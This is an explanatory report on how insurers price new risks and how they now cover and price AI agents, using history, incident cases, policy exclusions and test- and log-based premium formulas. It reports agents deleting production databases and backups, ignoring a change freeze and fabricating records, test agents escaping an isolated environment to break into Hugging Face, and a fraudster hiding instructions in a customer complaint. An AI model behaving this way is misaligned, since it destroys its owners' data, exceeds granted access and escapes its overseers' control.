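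Under the current terms, each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines the programme covers, plus 20% of anything above that. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $1 billion in losses would pay $360 million, and the government would pay the remaining $640 million. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year. The government charges nothing in advance and can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. It therefore avoids setting a price, much as the nuclear industry layer does.

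Insurers still had to price their own share. In 2002 three companies that modelled hurricanes and earthquakes released terrorism models. The modellers listed thousands of possible targets and the weapons attackers might use. Engineers could calculate with some confidence how much damage a truck bomb would do to a particular tower. To estimate the chance of an attack, the modellers relied on former intelligence and counter-terrorism officials to judge which targets and weapons were most likely. Some models assumed that attackers would switch to an easier target if guards protected the first one.

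Insurance Services Office used this kind of modelling to sort cities into price tiers, with New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco at the top. The ranking is plausible, but the overall price level is almost untested. The government has never had to pay under the programme, and it did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism. By the 3/n rule, 24 years without a payment are consistent with an annual chance of payment of up to 12.5%. Trout reports that underwriters consider the models very uncertain but better than nothing.

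### Testing wires instead of counting fires

The risks of electricity were easier for insurers to learn about than those of terrorism, because terrorists can seek out the least protected building. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recount that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazard of electricity. Its founder, the electrical engineer William Merrill, had come to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 world's fair. The laboratory tested products for insurers, and later published standards and labeled products that met them.

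Engineers can reproduce an electrical fault in a few hours, for example by passing too much current through a wire to see whether its insulation catches fire. Because a factory makes thousands of nearly identical wires, testing a few gives good evidence about the rest. The laboratory also sent inspectors to factories to check that manufacturers had not changed a product after it passed.

Insurers already covered the buildings against fire and had many years of claims to set prices from, so they did not have to turn these test results into a new accident rate. The tests only had to keep dangerous products out of the buildings, so that electrical fires did not make those prices too low. Insurers could also afford a mistake, since most fires damaged only one building and they could change the price at renewal.

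It is hard to say how much the laboratory itself contributed, because wiring codes and manufacturing improved over the same years and insurers had no comparison group of cities without tested products. But the method had a sound basis, because the test produced the same kind of failure that caused the claims.

### Asbestos and the thirty-year claim

Builders and shipyards used a lot of asbestos because it resists fire, and it would have passed a fire test easily. But workers who breathed in its fibres could develop mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears 20 to 50 years after first exposure.

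Some insurers noticed the danger of asbestos early. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the life insurer Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined to cover asbestos workers. Yet liability insurers kept covering asbestos manufacturers for decades at prices that allowed only for ordinary accidents and injuries. Life insurers faced early claims when workers got sick, but liability insurers had little to pay until courts held manufacturers responsible, and an important ruling, *Borel v. Fibreboard*, came only in 1973.

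Most of these policies covered injuries that occurred during the policy year, even if the victim sued much later. Suppose an insurer sold a manufacturer a one-year policy every year from 1945, and the first large claims arrived in 1975. The insurer could raise its price for 1976, but it had already sold 31 policies at the old price and could not change them. Cyber insurers had sold only two or three years of underpriced policies before they reacted to ransomware.

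Policy limits protected insurers less than they seemed to. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled in *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* that a manufacturer could claim under any policy in force between a worker's first exposure and the appearance of disease. An insurer that had capped its loss in each year could therefore face claims on policies from several decades at once.

RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll et al., 2005) estimates that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, costing manufacturers and insurers about $70 billion. Asbestos was also a major cause of the losses that nearly ruined Lloyd's around 1990. Insurers responded by excluding asbestos altogether. Many also switched some kinds of liability cover to "claims-made" policies, which pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. Insurers then learn sooner what a policy will cost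 them, but a customer that loses its insurance has no cover for later claims.

### Which substitutes worked?

Trout concludes from cases like these that insurers price a new risk competently if they have recognised it, and fail when they haven't thought of it. Covid-19 fits this well. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and fared fairly well, while insurers that covered lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns and paid heavily.

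The cyber evidence fits less well. Trout argues that insurers had priced in NotPetya because the cyber loss ratio was only 32.4% in 2017. But most of NotPetya's insured cost fell under silent cover in other policies, so it would not appear in that ratio. Trout also blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, although large ransomware claims began in 2019. Asbestos also fits poorly, because liability insurers kept selling cover for it after life insurers had recognised the danger.

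Inspection and testing worked best where the hazard was physical, engineers could see or reproduce the fault, and the product stayed the same after they examined it. Inspectors could also rank nuclear plants against one another. Trout cites evidence that the insurers' engineering scores agreed with the regulator's reports and with the industry's private safety index. This supports charging some plants more than others, but it doesn't show that the average price was right.

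Experts judged the size of a loss better than its frequency, in both terrorism models and cyber scenarios. Limits and backstops kept insurers solvent when a frequency was wrong, provided they knew which policies would have to pay. Neither the terrorism insurers of 2001 nor the asbestos insurers knew this. Yearly repricing helped only where claims arrived soon after the policy was sold. A retailer will probably find out within weeks if its AI agent issues a wrong refund, but the owner of an agent that gives bad pension advice may not face a claim for many years.

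These cases also make insurers look better than a complete record would. Historians can study the nuclear pools and Underwriters Laboratories because both lasted. Insurers that refused a new risk, or withdrew a product after a few bad years, left fewer records. Which lines last depends partly on luck. If large accidents happen on average once in 500 reactor-years, a pool has a 37% chance of covering its first 500 reactor-years without one. A pool with that luck would show a profit even if it had charged a tenth of the right price.

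## What losses have AI agents caused, and who insures them now?

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live databases of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent used a valid access credential with far too many permissions, and no hacker was involved. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) retells the story but doesn't give the cost. Other reports of losses caused by agents usually don't either.

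### Losses to the owner

A company that runs an agent is often the first to suffer from its mistakes. Trout and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that was told to freeze all changes but deleted a production database and created about 4,000 false records. In early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. The actuary Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, which an insurer would need to know before paying a claim.

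Insurers still rely on invented examples of mistaken payments. In one from Cowbell, a company's agent misreads which invoices are approved, pays some twice, and pays others for cancelled orders. A supplier then goes into liquidation, and the company cannot recover all of its money.

### Harm to customers and strangers

In the best-known case of harm to a customer, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer in 2022 about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline later had to pay C$812. The chatbot could only give information, but an agent like the retailer's could have issued the refund itself.

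Other cases are borderline. In July 2024 a California court let a discrimination suit proceed over Workday's software for screening job applicants. The court held that both Workday and the employers using the software could be directly liable. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens soon after its launch in January 2026. The leak came from a fault in the site's code, which an AI system had written, and not from something an agent did while running the site.

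Li considers it settled that an agent's owner is legally responsible for what it does, because the agent is not a legal person. The owner may also recover little from the company that supplied the model. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. If the retailer paid $20,000 a year for its model and the agent caused a $1 million loss, the retailer could recover at most 2% of that loss. Several developers do, however, protect their customers against copyright claims.

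### Claims against developers

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but CSIS writes that they touched no customer data. The two companies had no contract. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its report.

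The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, and California sued the company on 16 November. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

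The suit shows how hard it is for an insurer to estimate the size of such a claim. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, they would total $5 billion. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, but an insurer might not be allowed to pay such penalties.

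| Case | Type of system | Who suffered the loss | Known sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | Agent | Its owner | None published |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents under test | Another company | None published; $100 million in computing power requested |
| Air Canada, 2022 | Chatbot | A customer, then the airline | C$812 |
| Wolf River Electric, 2025 | Google's AI search summaries | A company they described falsely | $110 million claimed |
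| Anthropic copyright settlement | Training of models | Copyright holders | $1.5 billion |

The agent cases in this table have no known loss, and the known sums come from other kinds of AI. CSIS groups the Air Canada, Google and Anthropic cases with a $25 million fraud in which criminals imitated a company's executives. It attributes all four to the same failure, a system confidently producing false content, and concludes that premiums for AI are guesses. That conclusion is reasonable for agents, but these cases are poor evidence for it. Criminals committed the fraud deliberately, the copyright settlement concerned training material, and the $110 million is the amount a plaintiff is seeking. An underwriter who averaged these sums would learn almost nothing about the cost of a mistaken refund by an agent.

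### What incident databases leave out

Public databases contain many more cases. The Stanford AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024. To calculate a frequency, an insurer has to divide this count by the number of agents companies were running, which nobody knows. Even if every incident had involved an agent, the yearly frequency would be 0.36% with 100,000 agents in use and 0.0036% with 10 million.

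The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, relies on news reports and voluntary submissions, so Trout and colleagues treat its count as a minimum. More press attention can raise the count even if incidents have not become more common, but they suspect that underreporting is the bigger problem, because companies have little reason to publicise their own failures. News coverage also favours odd or dramatic failures, so a deleted inbox is more likely to be reported than an agent that overpays refunds by 3% every month, though the overpayments may cost far more.

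Lawsuits are easier to count, but the total depends on which suits one includes. In a George Washington University database, Trout and colleagues found 173 suits over generative AI filed from 2023 to 2025. Wolfe Research, using a broader definition, estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against American businesses in 2025. Insurers can't work out the average cost of a claim from either total, because a suit may fail and companies often settle on confidential terms, as Merck's insurers did.

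### Are agents becoming safer per task?

Trout and colleagues tried to get around the missing exposure data by comparing the growth of incidents with the growth of usage. They built an index for each, setting every data series to 1 in 2023 and averaging them. The incident index combines four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI
- lawsuits over generative AI
- OpenAI's figures on content complaints, moderation and reports of child abuse material
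- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending has double weight because the other measures mostly reflect consumer use.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Average change per year |
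|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1 | 3.77 | +94% |
| Usage index | 1 | 19.26 | +339% |
| Incidents per unit of usage | 1 | 0.196 | −56% |

Trout and colleagues round the growth rates to 100% and 350%. At these rates, incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), did the analysis, but the paper lists the weaknesses of its estimate at length.

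There are only three yearly figures, and some series have no data for 2023. The incident index also combines actual harm with misuse that a company prevented. A banned account or a report of child abuse material is very weak evidence of how often a refund agent will make a mistake. Trout and colleagues also excluded OpenAI's bulk removal of shared links, which made up more than 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative in 2024. That was probably right, since the company was only closing a feature, but a single exclusion like this can change the figures substantially.

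Trout and colleagues then repeated the calculation, leaving out one or two of the series each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only the companies' own reports, without public incidents or lawsuits, and its incident index reached about 146 in 2025. They attribute this mainly to the missing 2023 data, which is plausible.

The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the moderation figures fell by about 12% relative to messages. OpenAI may have detected a larger share of misuse in 2025, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, this comparison gives little reason to expect the combined index's 56% yearly fall to apply to any particular system.

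If the trend did apply to the retailer, the effect on its premium would depend on how the insurer measured exposure. If the retailer's use of its agent grew as fast as the usage index while incidents per task fell by 80%, it would have almost four times as many incidents a year. With the same average loss, a fair premium per policy-year would nearly quadruple, while a fair premium per task would fall by 80%. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that premiums follow usage. They also think the largest losses are growing, and a fivefold rise in the average loss would cancel the saving per task. The index doesn't include an absolute accident rate, so the underwriter would still have to guess the starting figure.

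### Cover that nobody priced

Most insurance for AI agents is still silent cover, meaning policies that neither name AI nor exclude it. Trout and colleagues, citing the broker Aon, say that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026. The exact share is doubtful, because the same paper reports that insurers often don't know how much AI their customers use. But most of the exposure probably was silent, since few companies had bought any other insurance for agents.

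Insurers have collected little information to correct this. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and warned that most answers were opinions, not data. Nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues find the gap between these results worrying, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because "mature" is a higher standard than "adequate" and the surveys covered different companies.

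A company with several insurance policies may find that none covers a loss caused by its AI agent. General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and claims over advertising, while professional liability covers mistakes in a company's services to clients. Cyber policies usually require a security failure, which is hard to show when an agent deletes records with a valid credential. If a policy covers only the actions of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, it may not cover an agent's actions. CSIS adds that insuring against a loss of money usually requires a separate crime policy, which most companies lack. The retailer could therefore lose $1 million to wrong refunds and have trouble finding a policy that covers the loss.

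### Insurers rewrite their policies

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Its main form, CG 40 47, changes a general liability policy so that it no longer covers injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to use it.

The form defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. The definition covers both a program that drafts advertisements and an agent that moves money, although the agent can do much more damage. In July 2026 the office confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

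Some insurers wrote broader exclusions. One from W.R. Berkley bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that the insurer could invoke this exclusion if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved. A customer could therefore lose its cover because of a false accusation.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. These figures don't show how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer can obtain an exclusion without using it. AIG, for instance, obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November, and that most brokers' clients had not checked whether their policies contained one.

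CSIS also cites a table by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that covers 14 AI risks and eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That total overstates how much insurers have stopped covering AI risks, because they never meant every type of policy to cover every risk. For example, a company needs only one policy that covers data leaks, and cyber policies still cover them.

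Cyber insurers have mostly kept AI within their policies. Executives and analysts told Reuters in August 2026 that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). Insurers were largely clarifying how existing terms apply to AI. QBE said it would keep paying claims when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

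Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, including one for a failure of a single model that harms many customers. They might also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. The retailer's agent is allowed to issue refunds, so a badly judged refund could easily be classified this way.

Even a policy that names AI may pay little. Salangsang gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover that could claim only $500,000 for an AI loss.

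### Policies that name AI

A small group of insurers and startups sells affirmative cover, which names the AI risk and has a price for it.

| Seller | What it covers | Other known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs below an agreed standard, such as a maximum error rate | On sale since 2018 |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Addition to a cyber policy; excludes companies that only use outside services such as ChatGPT |
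| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million; backed by insurers at Lloyd's |
| AIUC | Losses from AI, including agents | Up to $50 million; customers include the AI voice company ElevenLabs |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Claims-made policy for medium-sized and large companies, launched in January 2026 |
| Cowbell | "AI Incidents", including unapproved actions by an agent | For small and medium-sized companies, from 1 January 2027 |
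| Harbor | Risk that remains after its software has monitored agents and blocked bad actions | Raised $10 million by October 2026 |

These policies cover different events. A company with Munich Re's cover can claim when its model misses an agreed target, which both parties can measure. Testudo's policy requires a lawsuit, so it would not help PocketOS unless a customer sued. AXA XL's addition excludes the companies least able to inspect the model they rely on. The retailer would be one of them if it bought its agent from another company.

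Cowbell's policy comes closest to what the retailer needs. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an AI Incident can be an action without required approval, an inaccurate output, a data leak or a successful attempt to manipulate the agent. The policy may cover the cost of investigating and correcting the problem, legal claims and runaway usage charges. It may also cover money the policyholder cannot recover, if the loss came from manipulation, an unapproved action or a failure of controls. If a fraudster tricked the agent into paying, the retailer would probably have a claim. If the agent misjudged an honest complaint while staying within its authority, the refund might count as an inaccurate output, but the policy might not cover the lost money.

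None of these sellers has published premiums for its AI cover, and Cowbell has not announced a limit. Cowbell will sell its policy in the nonadmitted market (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*), so outsiders may learn much less about its rates than Romanosky and colleagues learned about cyber prices from state filings. Cowbell says it assesses how well a customer monitors its AI, how much authority the AI has and what controls apply.

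Trout and colleagues describe the existing policies as expensive and often narrow. More than 90% of business leaders in a Geneva Association survey wanted insurance for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a company that pays $20,000 a year for insurance, 10% is $2,000, half the $4,000 the retailer's underwriter calculated. People also tend to promise more in surveys than they later spend.

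Harbor both monitors the agents and uses its own money to cover the remaining risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor had raised $10 million. That would pay for ten losses of $1 million if Harbor spent nothing on staff or software, so its promise to pay is worth much more if it also has reinsurance.

### Caution or retreat?

Trout and colleagues regard exclusions as a healthy correction. An insurer that hasn't been charging for the risk of agents can exclude it, which keeps agents' losses from raising the price of ordinary liability insurance, and then sell separate cover for it. Customers also learn that they lack cover before a dispute reaches court. Cyber insurance developed in a similar way.

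CSIS sees the exclusions as a retreat that will slow AI adoption. Many businesses refuse to deal with a supplier that cannot prove it has insurance, so a company can lose a contract because of an exclusion even if its agent never makes a mistake. The policies that replace the lost cover pay at most $25 million to $50 million. That is far too little for a large AI developer but more than enough for the retailer, which has trouble finding a policy with suitable terms at a price it can afford.

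So far there is little evidence that exclusions have slowed adoption. About 60% of business leaders in one survey said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI, but they did so because they were worried about errors and malfunctions. Company spending on advanced AI more than tripled in 2025, before the standard exclusions took effect. CSIS says that most existing policies still cover AI, so its warning mainly concerns future renewals. For now, exclusions look like a sensible response by insurers that never asked about agents, but if customers cannot buy the cover back, insurers will have stopped covering the risk.

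CSIS and Trout and colleagues both worry that exclusions and silent cover limit what insurers learn about agents. An insurer that excludes agents pays no claims for them and gathers no data on the losses they cause. Silent cover is not much better, because an insurer may record a wrong refund under professional liability without noting that an agent made it. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report their AI policies, premiums and loss ratios separately, as the NAIC did for cyber insurance. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one that pilots use to report near misses. The insurers' reports would be more useful for pricing because they would include the number of policies as well as the cost of claims, though they would cover only agents that someone had agreed to insure.

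## Can tests and activity logs replace claims in pricing an AI agent?

An insurer with no claims data can still test the retailer's agent on thousands of invented complaints and count the refunds it gets wrong. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers set prices from such tests while claims are scarce, and keep testing once claims accumulate, because past claims come from older agents than the one a customer is using. Trout works for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents and would gain if other insurers accepted the method. The other contributors include staff of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

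The broker Lockton has warned that insurers may have to underwrite and price AI agents' transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

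The first three terms make up the expected loss. To estimate severity, an underwriter can start with what the same mistake costs when a person or an ordinary program makes it. If a chatbot reproduces copyrighted text, for example, its owner could face much the same lawsuit as if an employee had done it.

Trout and colleagues would set the upper end of severity by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Testers might pose as customers and try to talk the retailer's agent into refunding orders that never existed. If they obtain $50,000, the insurer knows that a loss can be at least that large, but if they obtain nothing, it knows only that these testers failed in the time they had. A payment system that rejects any refund above $500, or refunds totaling more than $10,000 a day, limits this kind of loss more firmly.

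An insurer can estimate the probability of failure from a performance evaluation, which tests how often a particular AI system fails at tasks like those it will do in use. Trout and colleagues consider this more useful for pricing than a benchmark, which compares many models on a standard set of questions, because two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates. One may have better instructions, better access to records or stricter checks on its output. When several agents work together, testers can also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others spread the error.

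Exposure is how much the agent does. Insurers usually estimate it from a company's revenue or size, but a small firm whose agents handle every customer may have more exposure than a large one that uses an agent only to summarise documents. Trout and colleagues would measure usage directly, as some car insurers do when they record how customers drive.

The remaining terms are multipliers. The first covers features of the system, such as whether it acts or only recommends. An underwriter could also check whether the agent follows the "rule of two", which says it should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. The retailer's agent has all three, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. A fraudster could therefore hide an instruction in a complaint and have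 the agent act on it. The sector multiplier would be higher for an agent at a brokerage than for one that manages a shop's stock. The last multiplier covers the chance that one model fails for many customers at once, and Trout and colleagues consider it the most uncertain.

The system multiplier can count an agent's safeguards twice. If the testers ran the agent with them on, the failure rate already includes the effect of the safeguards, and a further discount would make the premium too low. An insurer can avoid this by using the multiplier only for features that the test did not cover.

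### Two failures in 10,000 tasks

Suppose testers give the retailer's agent 10,000 realistic complaints and find two harmful failures. The retailer expects 50,000 complaints a year. The underwriter assumes that 5% of harmful failures lead to a claim, and that the average claim is $20,000. The expected loss is

2/10,000 × 50,000 × 5% × $20,000 = $10,000

This means ten harmful failures a year and one claim every two years. With every multiplier at 1 and a 10% profit margin, the formula gives a premium of $11,111, but it has no separate term for expenses or for errors in the estimates. Adding the loadings from the retailer's first example (30% for risk and 25% of the premium for expenses) raises the premium to $20,000, or 40 cents per complaint.

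Two failures are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. One more would have raised the estimate by half. If failures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, which gives an expected loss of about $1,200 to $36,000 from sampling error alone.

A developer can also repeat a test and report only the best result. An agent with a true rate of two harmful failures per 10,000 tasks has about a 14% chance of completing a 10,000-task test without one. A developer that ran the test five times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one clean result to show an insurer. An insurer should therefore ask for the results of every run, or do the testing itself.

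Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a 10% error in any of them changes the expected loss by 10%. The input with the largest possible percentage error therefore matters most. In the table below, the range for failures is the confidence interval, and the other ranges are assumptions.

| Input | Value used | Possible range | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints a year | 50,000 | 47,500 to 52,500 | $9,500 to $10,500 |
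| Harmful failures per 10,000 complaints | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | $1,200 to $36,000 |
| Share of failures that lead to a claim | 5% | 1% to 20% | $2,000 to $40,000 |
| Average claim | $20,000 | $10,000 to $40,000 | $5,000 to $20,000 |

The failure rate is the most uncertain input here, with a 30-fold range, but more testing can narrow it. If testers found 200 failures in a million complaints, the expected loss would lie between about $8,700 and $11,500. The share of failures that lead to a claim would then matter most, and testing can't measure it because the customers in the tests are invented and don't file claims.

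### The loss that never appears in a test

The retailer's underwriter originally worried about a $1 million loss occurring once in 500 policy-years. At 50,000 complaints a year, that is once in 25 million complaints. By the 3/n rule, testers would need 75 million complaints without such a loss to bring the upper bound down to that rate. A performance evaluation can help price frequent, modest losses, but it provides almost no direct evidence about rare, large ones.

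*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for forecasting rare failures from smaller tests. The method estimates how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, even if none has appeared yet. It then measures how fast the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of questions grows, and extends the trend. Using 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of its forecasts about misuse.

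That margin is useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but wide for setting a price. If the estimate can be off by a factor of ten in either direction, an expected loss estimated at $10,000 could be anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000. The retailer's insurer would also have to extend the trend much further, since 25 million complaints is 2,500 times the size of its test.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts can also fail when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. A new refund fraud would be one example. Testers can include more of the inputs most likely to cause trouble, but the same paper warns that provoking severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

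### Pricing from an activity log

An activity log, also called a trace, records an agent's messages and tool calls during a task. Xu and colleagues use such logs in a method they call trace-economic underwriting. The unit they insure is an episode, which consists of one customer, one task and the log of the agent's work. They argue that an insurer cannot price an agent from the name of its model, because an agent that overwrites a database may cost nothing in a test environment and a great deal at a bank.

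Fixed rules give each action in the log a score:

action score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution)

Reach is how much the action affects, and attribution is how clearly the log could prove that the agent caused a loss. Irreversibility is 0 for reading a file, 0.10 for changing a file whose earlier versions are saved, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, a read-only action always scores zero.

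The method combines the average score with the scores of the worst actions and converts the result into a chance of failure. The expected claim is that chance times the insured part of the loss, with a discount if the cause would be hard to prove. The premium is

P = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × tail loss

Tail loss is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. θ is an ordinary loading, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for extreme losses.

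In the paper's worked example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates, then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or check something, so they score zero. The repair scores 0.081 and the database update 0.621. Under the paper's rules, these scores give a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues then add 5% of that loss (θ), 30% of an estimated $18,327 tail loss (λ) and $50 for administration, which gives a premium of $12,324.

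That is a lot to pay for cover on ten actions, especially since Xu and colleagues put the cost of an engineer's review at $80. They would therefore also use the scores to stop an agent before it does something irreversible, and require a review whenever it would save more in expected claims than it costs. In this example, a review would be worth buying if it prevented at least 1.3% of the expected loss.

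The price depends heavily on how the rules treat the worst actions. The example counts only the database update, but elsewhere the paper averages the worst fifth of actions, which here means two. That average is 0.351, which lowers the chance of failure to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The chance of failure is then below the 15% threshold at which the paper would stop the agent.

Converting scores to probabilities also requires data. The default settings give even an episode with no risky actions a 4.7% chance of failure. For the retailer, that would mean 2,350 failures a year, compared with the ten predicted from the performance evaluation. Xu and colleagues expect insurers to adjust the settings for each kind of work, using a small set of logs with known outcomes.

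### Why permissions matter

Xu and colleagues would insure an agent only in a defined role that fixes the kind of task and limits what the agent may do. The retailer's agent might be allowed only to read orders, reply to customers and refund up to $500. Its logs would then be similar enough for an insurer to learn from them.

They support this with a theorem about how many past episodes an insurer needs before logs are sure to improve its prices. That number grows in proportion to how many features the insurer has to track. A role with 20 features per action and at most 50 actions has at most 1,000 features, but there is no such limit for an agent that may do anything. The theorem assumes that episodes are independent and come from an unchanging process, so an insurer would have to start counting episodes again after a major change of model.

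A narrow role also helps in ways that don't depend on the theorem. The $500 limit caps the cost of one wrong refund whatever the failure rate is, and a claims adjuster can easily check whether the agent stayed within its permissions. But a narrow role makes the agent less useful to a customer who bought it to handle unusual requests.

### How accurate are the prices?

Xu and colleagues tested their pricing method on 25,000 simulated episodes. A flat price for everyone who used the same product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average. Basing prices on the customer, task and activity log cut that error by 97%, to $569.

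Pricing in the simulation was much easier than real underwriting. For each episode, the researchers drew a true chance of failure and generated most of the scores for the agent's actions from it, with some random noise. They priced the episode from the scores and compared the price with the true chance of failure times an assumed average loss. The $569 therefore measures how well the method recovered a number the researchers had already built into the scores.

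The flat price did badly partly because the assumed losses differed so much between types of work. A failed financial task cost $501,000 on average and a failed document task $4,100. Any method that distinguished the two would have greatly improved on a flat price, including an ordinary rate schedule with a factor for each type of work.

Real logs were harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' attempts at software tasks. Given one failed attempt and one successful one, their calibrated score rated the failure as riskier 64% of the time (guessing would be right 50% of the time). A simpler model that used only a count of the tools in each log was right 66% of the time, and a neural network trained on the order of the tools was right 68% of the time. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a customer or a claims adjuster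 can see how it works. That is a reasonable choice for a contract, but a signal this weak cannot support large price differences between similar customers.

An insurer that scored the retailer's agent with the settings from coding might even charge more for the safer episodes. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, Xu and colleagues found that agents that did little could be more likely to fail, because a company rule had stopped them from acting.

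The researchers added invented customers and losses to 1,000 of the SWE-smith logs so that they could calculate claims. They estimated that reviewing the riskiest 18.8% of episodes would reduce the tail loss by 72%, to $3,069. Reviewing every episode involving a tool on a fixed list of dangerous tools would cover 25.7% of episodes and leave a tail loss of $5,018. The ranking of the two policies is plausible, but the 72% is less certain because nobody reviewed these agents while they worked and the researchers had to assume how much of each loss a review would prevent.

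Xu and colleagues also asked for expert checks on 300 logs, and a reviewer accepted 295 of the labels unchanged. The reviewer saw the suggested labels first, which makes agreement more likely. The reviewer gave the explanation of the loss a full "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and a "partial" in the rest. The check supports the way the rules classify actions, but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a comparison of policies, not as final rates.

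An insurer with a good estimate of the expected loss could still lose money. In a separate simulation with the loading λ at 0.3, the value in the worked example, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of cases. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. Another simulation, in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), uses a general pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover stress losses, expenses and capital. Without claims data, an underwriter still has to choose between such loadings by judgement, as cyber insurers did in their rate schedules.

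### Would a better score mean fewer claims?

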